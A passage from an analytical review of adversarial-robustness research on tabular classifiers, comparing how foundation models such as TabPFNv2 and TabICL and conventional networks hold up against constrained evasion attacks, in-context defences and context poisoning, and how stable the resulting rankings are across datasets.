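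Better clean performance did not bring better robustness. Both foundation models have a Matthews correlation of 0.928 on URL, above all five conventional networks, and STG has the lowest of the seven at 0.839. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the foundation models also differ from the others in architecture and, on LCLD, in how many real rows they were given.

### What a gradient-only test would miss

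TabICL scores 82.9% on URL under CAPGD, the highest of any network in that test, including STG. Adding MOEVA's search lowers its score to 20.2%. Testing with gradients alone would therefore have made TabICL look like the most robust of the seven phishing detectors, when it is easy to fool.

The transfer results suggest that CAPGD fails here because TabICL's gradients are unhelpful. Phishing addresses altered to fool RLN leave TabICL at 17.5% accuracy, lower than when CAA attacks TabICL directly. Nearly all of CAA's successes against RLN come from CAPGD, so a gradient attack works on TabICL when the gradients come from another network. On LCLD, rows altered to fool VIME leave TabICL at 8.8% and TabPFNv2 at 9.9%, about as low as direct attacks do.

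Lengthening the MOEVA search from 50 to 200 generations also lowers robust accuracy on URL, by more than half for both foundation models. The 25.2% and 20.2% in the table come from 100 generations, so they are best read as upper limits. On LCLD, the longer search made no meaningful difference.

A larger context does not provide much protection either. Djilani and colleagues tried contexts of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows and mostly found small effects, with a slight improvement on URL. But on LCLD, TabPFNv2 became much easier to fool as its context grew. They suspect that a small sample represents the dataset's more than a million loans poorly, but did not test that.

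### Whether a secret context protects the model

An attacker may know which foundation model a bank uses, since anyone can download one, but not which loans are in the model's context. Djilani and colleagues simulated this by building attacks on a copy of the model with a different context, then testing them on the original. The resulting robust accuracies follow.

| What the attacker has | LCLD, TabPFNv2 (%) | LCLD, TabICL (%) | WIDS, TabPFNv2 (%) | WIDS, TabICL (%) |
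|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the real context | 46.0 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 |
| A separate sample from the same training data | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| The exact context | 9.2 | 10.1 | 30.8 | 30.5 |

On LCLD, keeping the context secret raises both models' robust accuracy from about 10% to 28% or more against some attacks, but attacks built on VIME reduce it to 10% or less without using the context. VIME trained on the full set of LCLD loans, so these attacks require a lot of similar data. Secrecy protects TabPFNv2 better on URL, where no attack built on another model reduces its robust accuracy below 62%, compared with about 25% for an attacker who has the exact context.

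### Hardening the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. **Adversarial fine-tuning** (AFT) applies ordinary adversarial training to the pretrained weights:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(h(x + δ | X, Y, θ), y) ]

The context (X, Y) is fixed in this formula, but the procedure must draw both context rows and practice targets from the same training data.

1. Divide the training rows into parts. Set one part aside as targets and use the rest as context.
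2. Attack the targets with a budget of 0.3, keeping their correct labels.
3. Have the model classify the altered targets, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss.
4. Repeat with each part as the targets, then divide the rows differently and start again, for up to 20 passes.

At prediction time the model uses its new weights with the original, unaltered context.

**Adversarial in-context learning** (AICL) leaves the weights alone and changes the context rows by some amount δ*:

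min over δ* of E[ max over δ of L(h(x + δ | X + δ*, Y, θ), y) ]

AICL also splits the rows into five parts, then sets aside and attacks one part at a time. It puts the altered rows back into the context in place of the originals, with their correct labels, so the context already contains altered rows when the next part is attacked. Every attack starts from the clean version of a row, so the changes never build up beyond the budget. A fixed mask keeps some rows clean throughout.

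If TabPFNv2 works like a weighted vote among rows, legitimate rows get most of the weight when a phishing address is altered to look legitimate. AICL might help by adding correctly labeled phishing rows with similar alterations, which can take some of that weight.

The theory behind AICL is weaker than it appears from the formula. The formula's goal is to find the context that minimises the worst-case loss, but the algorithm inserts rows that the attack altered to raise the loss. Djilani and colleagues call the algorithm a heuristic and prove that it converges under five assumptions. One assumption is that each replacement lowers the worst-case loss on held-out data on average, which is most of what needs to be shown. They acknowledge that their smoothness assumption may fail because the network is sometimes numerically unstable.

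### Results of the two defences

Each defence can use either CAPGD or the full CAA to alter its rows. The table shows the hardened model's robust accuracy against CAA with a budget of 0.5.

| Model | Defence | LCLD (%) | URL (%) | WIDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | AFT with CAPGD | 12.8 | 31.8 | 25.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | AFT with CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
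| TabPFNv2 | AICL with CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | AICL with CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | None | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL | AFT with CAPGD | 4.3 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| TabICL | AFT with CAA | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL | AICL with CAPGD | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| TabICL | AICL with CAA | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

Fine-tuning the weights achieves little and sometimes makes the model worse. Changing the context instead (AICL), using CAA, raises robust accuracy by 21 to 55 points. A shifted threshold is not the main reason, since the share of legitimate addresses that TabICL flags on URL rises only from about 4% to 6%. Clean performance drops slightly, most for TabICL on WIDS, where the Matthews correlation falls from 0.420 to 0.394. AICL with CAPGD does worse than either kind of fine-tuning for TabPFNv2 on URL, although Djilani and colleagues write that AICL beats fine-tuning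 in all cases.

Fine-tuning may have done poorly partly because the initial learning rate was very small, at 10⁻⁶. The published results include no search over other values, so they don't establish that the weights of these models can't be hardened.

AICL protects mainly against the attack that produced its rows. On URL, TabPFNv2 hardened with CAPGD keeps 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, which is no real improvement on the undefended model. The best results in the table may therefore overstate robustness, because the same attack supplied both the defence and the test. Djilani and colleagues ran longer searches on the original models, but for the hardened models they report neither these searches nor attacks transferred from other networks. Both checks lowered TabICL's score on URL before hardening, so they would be the first to run on the hardened models.

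Hardening also takes time. With CAPGD, AICL took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on LCLD and five and a half on WIDS, roughly as long as fine-tuning. Much of a foundation model's appeal is that it needs no training, but a bank that regularly refreshes its context would presumably have to repeat the hardening.

### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

The next table compares the hardened foundation models with conventional networks. "Flagged" is the false-positive rate. TabNet is missing because its models collapsed or flagged most harmless rows.

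| Model | Training or defence | LCLD flagged (%) | LCLD robust (%) | URL flagged (%) | URL robust (%) | WIDS flagged (%) | WIDS robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | AICL with CAA | 31 | 41.2 | 6 | 69.4 | 13 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | AICL with CAA | 30 | 39.6 | 6 | 75.6 | 18 | 54.7 |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 45 | 69.9 | 8 | 52.9 | 20 | 65.2 |
| RLN | Adversarial | 39 | 63.0 | 9 | 52.3 | 21 | 66.6 |
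| VIME | Adversarial | 35 | 10.2 | 8 | 67.8 | 17 | 52.3 |
| STG | Adversarial | 6 | 13.4 | 22 | 89.8 | 10 | 45.1 |
| STG | Standard | 36 | 52.6 | 9 | 56.9 | 22 | 63.6 |

On URL, the hardened TabICL is arguably the best model here. STG scores higher after adversarial training but flags nearly four times as many legitimate addresses. TabICL has higher robust accuracy and fewer false positives than TabTransformer, RLN and VIME.

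Conventional networks do better on the other two datasets. RLN and TabTransformer lead both hardened foundation models by more than 20 points on LCLD and more than 10 on WIDS. Even STG with no defence beats the foundation models on both datasets, although it flags more harmless rows. Djilani and colleagues argue that AICL is at least more consistent, citing STG's 13.4% on LCLD, but that low score comes mostly from STG's threshold.

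Results on HELOC, a homeowner credit dataset, support the case for AICL, which raises TabPFNv2 from 0.3% to 35.4% and TabICL from 10.9% to 40.8%. RLN, the best adversarially trained network that did not collapse, reaches 24.5%.

These comparisons favor the foundation models, because the conventional networks were trained on rows from plain PGD and on nothing like MOEVA's output. AICL with CAPGD is a closer match to that training, and with it the foundation models drop to 25.9% and 31.0% on URL, well below the 52% to 68% of RLN, TabTransformer and VIME. The hardened TabICL might therefore lose its lead on URL if the conventional networks were trained on CAA's rows, but Djilani and colleagues did not test this.

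### Newer models and attacks on the context

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5, a newer version of TabPFNv2, alongside TabICL and XGBoost on two network intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. For each model, they trained a small MLP to imitate its output probabilities, ran a gradient attack on the MLP, and tested the altered rows on the real model. The attack could change every feature by up to ε standard deviations and did not enforce relationships between features, so many of the altered rows may not correspond to possible traffic.

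The study's most useful addition is a control with random noise of the same size as the attack. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack's success rate exceeded that of noise by up to 38.0 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. For TabICL, the gap was 35.1 points at the smallest budget but only 0.6 at the largest, because noise alone then caused almost as many errors. On N-BaIoT, the largest gaps were 54.3 points for TabPFN-2.5, 52.0 for XGBoost and 51.4 for TabICL. The models' ranking was not stable across the two datasets. TabICL was the most sensitive to tiny changes on CIC-IDS2017, but on N-BaIoT the attack had almost no advantage over noise against it at the smallest budget.

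The study confirms that evasion attacks still work on a newer foundation model and don't need its gradients. It can't show whether TabPFN-2.5 is more robust than TabPFNv2 under feature constraints, and Nassiri and colleagues recommend a comparison with the full CAA. TabPFN-2.5 accepts larger tables with more features, which might make it possible to include the botnet data that TabPFNv2 could not handle.

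Most other 2026 work attacks the context (poisoning) rather than the row under test (evasion). Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the context rows that receive the most attention and distorted the distances between feature values, to see whether each model failed in the way expected from its voting or averaging rule. Such tests help explain the models, but doing well on them would not imply resistance to CAA.

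*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) attacked the still newer TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 on 30 datasets by placing an exact copy of the target row in the context with the wrong label. One copy among as many as 2,400 context rows flipped 65% of TabPFN's previously correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's, and three copies flipped almost all of them. Copies with the correct label flipped almost none. A conventional model, a random forest trained on the same poisoned rows, also misclassified the target almost every time. With a foundation model, though, the false row takes effect at once, and the attacker can delete it after the prediction.

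These results are relevant to AICL because the defence also depends on a few well-placed context rows being able to change a prediction. Anyone who hardens a model this way would also need to control who can write to the context. Djilani and colleagues assume in their tests that nobody has tampered with it.

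## How stable the rankings are

The rankings so far depend on the tester's choice of dataset, attack length, size of the permitted change, and number of training runs per network, and on whether the attack enforces the constraints. With standard training, STG stays first under most changes to these choices, but the order of the other four networks often changes.

### Whether the datasets agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exact opposites and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n items without ties,

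ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. This is the calculation for the phishing and credit data, using the CAA scores for standard training from Simonetto and colleagues.

| Network | Rank on URL | Rank on LCLD | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| VIME | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| TabNet | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| RLN | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| TabTransformer | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The same calculation gives the other correlations.

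| Datasets | Standard, all five | Standard, without STG | Adversarial, all five | Adversarial, without TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL and LCLD | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| URL and WIDS | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| LCLD and WIDS | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With standard training, the rankings agree across datasets only because STG ranks first on all three. The order of the other architectures on one dataset doesn't help predict their order on another.

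Rankings of only five networks give very weak statistical evidence, though. Two random orders of five names correlate at 0.5 or more about 23% of the time, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant at the usual 5% level. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. On URL, TabNet beats RLN by 0.2 percentage points, or about three of the roughly 1,430 phishing addresses in the test set. When Djilani and colleagues attacked the networks again, those two swapped places, which is enough to raise the correlation between the URL and WIDS rankings from 0.5 to 0.8.

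STG's first place on all three datasets is harder to attribute to luck. If each dataset's ranking were random, the chance of the same network coming first on all three would be 1 in 25.

Adversarial training makes the architectures' ranking on URL differ from their rankings on LCLD and WIDS. Shifted thresholds contribute to this, especially for TabNet and STG, but they can't explain all of it, because the order also changes among VIME, RLN and TabTransformer, whose false-positive rates stay fairly steady. Of these three, VIME ranks first on URL and last on both LCLD and WIDS.

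Rankings can also differ between datasets from the same field, such as LCLD and HELOC, which both concern consumer credit. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, adversarially trained TabTransformer has the highest robust accuracy of the five networks on LCLD, at 69.9%, and the lowest on HELOC, at 2.4%.

### Longer searches

Running MOEVA's genetic search for longer changes the rankings most on the botnet data. RLN ranks first at 50 generations, with 95.8%, but falls to third at the default 100 and is tied with TabNet for last at 1,000.

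On URL, TabNet drops from 11.0% to 0.3% under the longer search, moving from third place to last. The rankings on LCLD and WIDS stay the same.

The rankings are also more similar across datasets under the longer search. The average correlation across all six pairs of URL, LCLD, WIDS and CTU rises from 0.39 at 100 generations to 0.63 at 1,000, and the correlation between URL and WIDS reaches 0.9. Stopping the attack too early therefore probably caused some of the apparent disagreement between datasets, although an average over five networks is still a rough figure.

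Increasing the number of gradient steps has a much smaller effect. Raising CAPGD's iterations from 10 to 100 lowers scores by at most about 4 points and changes the order only on URL, where RLN and TabTransformer swap the last two places.

Djilani and colleagues found that longer searches also affect XGBoost and random forests. MOEVA is the only attack used on these tree models, so a short search probably overstates their robustness more than that of the networks.

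### Larger permitted changes

The table shows STG's lead over the next-best network, in percentage points, as the perturbation budget ε grows. A negative number means another network scored higher.

| Budget ε | URL | LCLD | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.7 | 35.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 36.3 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −2.3 | 41.8 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

STG leads or ties for first up to ε = 1, but by then it no longer clearly leads VIME on URL. The 0.2-point gap between them is far smaller than the 3.1-point spread between STG's own attack runs. At ε = 5, STG falls to 0.0% on URL and RLN ranks first with 2.3%, but the order is meaningless because every network has failed by that point.

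The foundation models seem to behave differently. Djilani and colleagues report that these models' robust accuracy levels off between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, except on WIDS. TabPFNv2 would then stay at about 25% on URL and overtake STG, which drops to 16.1% in the 2024 tests. But a longer search more than halves TabPFNv2's score on the same data, so the plateau probably occurs because the default search can't make use of the larger perturbations allowed.

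Among the defended models, Simonetto and colleagues found that augmentation mostly kept its advantage on URL under stronger attacks. Their comparison slightly favours augmentation because it sets the best of six augmented networks against a single network trained without synthetic data, and the best of six would tend to win even if the synthetic data had no effect.

### Checking the attack against itself

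A perfect attack would never leave a network with a higher score at a larger budget, as CAA did with STG on LCLD. Let R(ε) be a network's true robust accuracy and m(ε) the measured one. An attack can miss harmful rows but can't invent them, so m(ε) is never below R(ε), and

R(ε) ≤ the lowest m(ε′) measured at any budget ε′ ≤ ε

In the results from Simonetto and colleagues, 5 of the 20 pairings of network and dataset, including STG on LCLD, fail this check because their scores rise between ε = 1 and ε = 5. On LCLD, TabTransformer goes from 2.2% to 7.1% and VIME from 0.3% to 2.2%. On WIDS, TabNet goes from 1.9% to 5.2%. RLN's rise on LCLD, from 0.0% to 0.1%, is too small to matter.

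CAPGD's step size may partly explain this. It starts at 2ε, so at ε = 5 the first step has a length of 10. If LCLD's 47 columns each run from 0 to 1, no two rows can be more than √47, or about 6.9, apart. The first step would then land outside the range of the data, and the attack has only ten iterations to correct for this.

A longer search can also produce a weaker attack. TabTransformer's score on LCLD rises from 7.9% at 100 generations to 10.5% at 1,000. Testers would get a tighter bound by counting every row successfully attacked in any run than by using only the longest run.

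Adversarial rows built against one network can be used to check whether a direct attack on another model was strong enough. The random forest appears to rank second on LCLD, where MOEVA leaves it at 27.5%. But in the transfer tests by Djilani and colleagues, which use the same constraints and budget, loans altered to fool RLN leave it at 7.8% and loans altered to fool VIME leave it at 6.5%. If the nine models in that study are ranked by their lowest known scores, the forest drops to fifth, behind STG, XGBoost and both foundation models. The 2021 results for random forests may also overstate their robustness, because they came from a genetic search like MOEVA.

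Nine models are a slightly better basis for comparing datasets than five. The correlation in these lowest scores is 0.53 between URL and LCLD, 0.20 between URL and WIDS, and 0.12 between LCLD and WIDS. Adding more kinds of model therefore doesn't produce a ranking that holds across datasets either.

Simonetto and colleagues removed the parts of the CAPGD attack one at a time to see what each contributed. TabNet's score rises from 10.2% to 42.3% on WIDS without the adaptive step size, and from 6.3% to 30.4% on LCLD without the repair of broken equations at each iteration. A weakened attack can therefore greatly overstate how robust a network is, but STG still comes first on URL, LCLD and WIDS under every weakened version.

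**Old attacks under the same name.** The 2023 version of the attack paper, by Simonetto and colleagues, reports that an older gradient attack called CPGD cut RLN to 21.7% on URL and 1.9% on LCLD. In the 2024 version, CPGD leaves RLN at 92.8% and 68.3%. The networks were probably the same. Both versions describe ten iterations with a step that starts at ε/10 and shrinks tenfold each time. If each step has its stated length, the attack can travel at most

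ε · (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) = ε/9

or about 0.06 when ε is 0.5. It is hard to see how so short an attack could have done the damage reported in 2023, so the two papers most likely used different code or settings. Part of CAPGD's huge margin over CPGD in 2024 may come from that difference.

CAA's scores changed much less between the two versions. On LCLD, TabTransformer fell from 13.5% to 7.9% and VIME from 6.6% to 2.4%. The three networks in both papers kept the same order on every shared dataset.

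None of the later studies discussed here runs a newer attack than CAA on these five trained networks. A stronger attack could change their ranking, as the longer search did on CTU, and the highest scores could fall the most.

### Rankings from an attack that ignores the constraints

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked every model in TabularBench without telling the attack about the constraints. These are the robust accuracies on URL.

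| Network | Standard, constraints ignored (%) | Standard, CAA (%) | Adversarial, constraints ignored (%) | Adversarial, CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 8.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| STG | 59.6 | 58.0 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 49.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 11.0 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

With standard training, RLN and TabTransformer rank highest for robustness under the attack that ignores constraints and lowest under CAA. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.5. A phishing detector chosen using the weaker attack would miss nearly nine in ten altered addresses.

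RLN scores 90.1% because a row counts as correctly classified when the attack's version of it is invalid. RLN's clean recall is 94.4%, so the attack found valid inputs that fooled it for only about 4% of phishing addresses. The high score reflects the attack's failure to satisfy the constraints and is very weak evidence of RLN's robustness.

The same test gives the wrong answer about training. Judged by it, adversarial training makes RLN much worse, while CAA shows a large improvement.

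CAA's two stages may explain this reversal. If the version without constraints also runs MOEVA only where CAPGD has failed, the attack on an address stops once CAPGD fools the network with an impossible row, and MOEVA never runs on that address. Adversarial training blocks most of CAPGD's attempts, so MOEVA runs on many more addresses, and some of the altered rows it produces happen to be valid. The scores for STG and VIME fit this explanation, since both resist CAPGD fairly well even with standard training and both score nearly the same on the two tests. Counting how many rows reached MOEVA in each run would show whether the explanation is right.

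Simonetto and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between the two scores across all versions of each network. With standard training, it is 0.15 on LCLD, 0.22 on CTU, 0.46 on URL and 0.62 on WIDS. After adversarial training, it rises to 0.76 on LCLD and 0.91 on WIDS, and is close to 1 on CTU and URL.

On LCLD, the attack without knowledge of the constraints found no valid way to fool any of the 70 credit models, so its "robust accuracy" is their clean recall. The rise from 0.15 to 0.76 is therefore the same rise that the researchers reported between clean and robust performance. It is not evidence that the weaker attack has become a better test.

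These results are a good reason to distrust rankings from benchmarks, such as TabAttackBench, that do not enforce relations between features. The problem may be smaller for adversarially trained models, but finding out would require running a constrained attack as well.

### Attack seeds are not training runs

The published scores vary across five random seeds, usually by less than 1 point. The main exception among the networks with standard training is VIME on CTU, at 4.7 points. These small spreads can make the scores look more precise than they are, because the seeds affect only the attack, not the training. Clean recall has a deviation of 0.000 for every model in TabularBench, which five separately trained networks would almost never produce.

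The other papers do not fill this gap. Djilani and colleagues reused TabularBench's networks, and the 2023 paper probably tested the same ones, so the results of four papers seem to come from one set of trained networks.

The choice of rows also adds a little variation. TabTransformer's clean recall on LCLD is 70.6% in the 2023 paper, 69.5% in 2024 and 70.2% in 2025. A fixed network makes the same predictions on the same loans, so the researchers must have attacked different samples. Gaps of about one percentage point on LCLD are therefore too small to interpret.

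TabularBench's augmented models can partly substitute for repeated training, because each architecture has seven versions per dataset, each trained separately. The table counts how often each architecture has the highest robust accuracy across the seven versions. It excludes TabNet and all collapsed models.

| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| URL | STG 6, VIME 1 | STG 6, VIME 1 |
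| LCLD | STG 7 | STG 4, TabTransformer 3 |
| WIDS | STG 4, RLN 2, one tie between them | RLN 6, STG 1 |

With standard training, STG's lead on LCLD looks solid, but its lead on WIDS looks little better than chance. After adversarial training, the winner depends on the dataset, and STG's wins on URL are partly due to a threshold that flags many legitimate addresses. The synthetic rows also change the networks, so these counts reflect both augmentation and chance.

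The same versions give a rough idea of how large a gap must be to be reliable. RLN's seven adversarially trained versions on URL range from 54.7% to 66.1%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If retraining alone caused that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4·√2, or about 5.7 points, and only gaps above roughly 11 points would stand out from chance. STG's 46-point lead on LCLD is well above that threshold, but its leads of 8.5 points on URL and 2.9 on WIDS are below it. Averaging five training runs per network would lower the threshold to about 5 points.

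Foundation models need no training on the user's table, but the rows they use as context can vary in a similar way. When Djilani and colleagues attacked these models through copies with resampled contexts, scores varied by 2 to 12 points, compared with about 1 point or less when the attacker had the exact context. These scores measure how well attacks transfer rather than how robust each context is, but they suggest that the choice of context rows matters far more than the attack's random seed. The main scores for both foundation models come from a single context per dataset.

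Other researchers could add the missing training runs to TabularBench's public leaderboard, since Simonetto and colleagues invite submissions and their software also supports a plain MLP. But the benchmark's default attack stops at 100 generations, so a newly trained RLN could score near 94% in the botnet table and still fail completely against a longer search.
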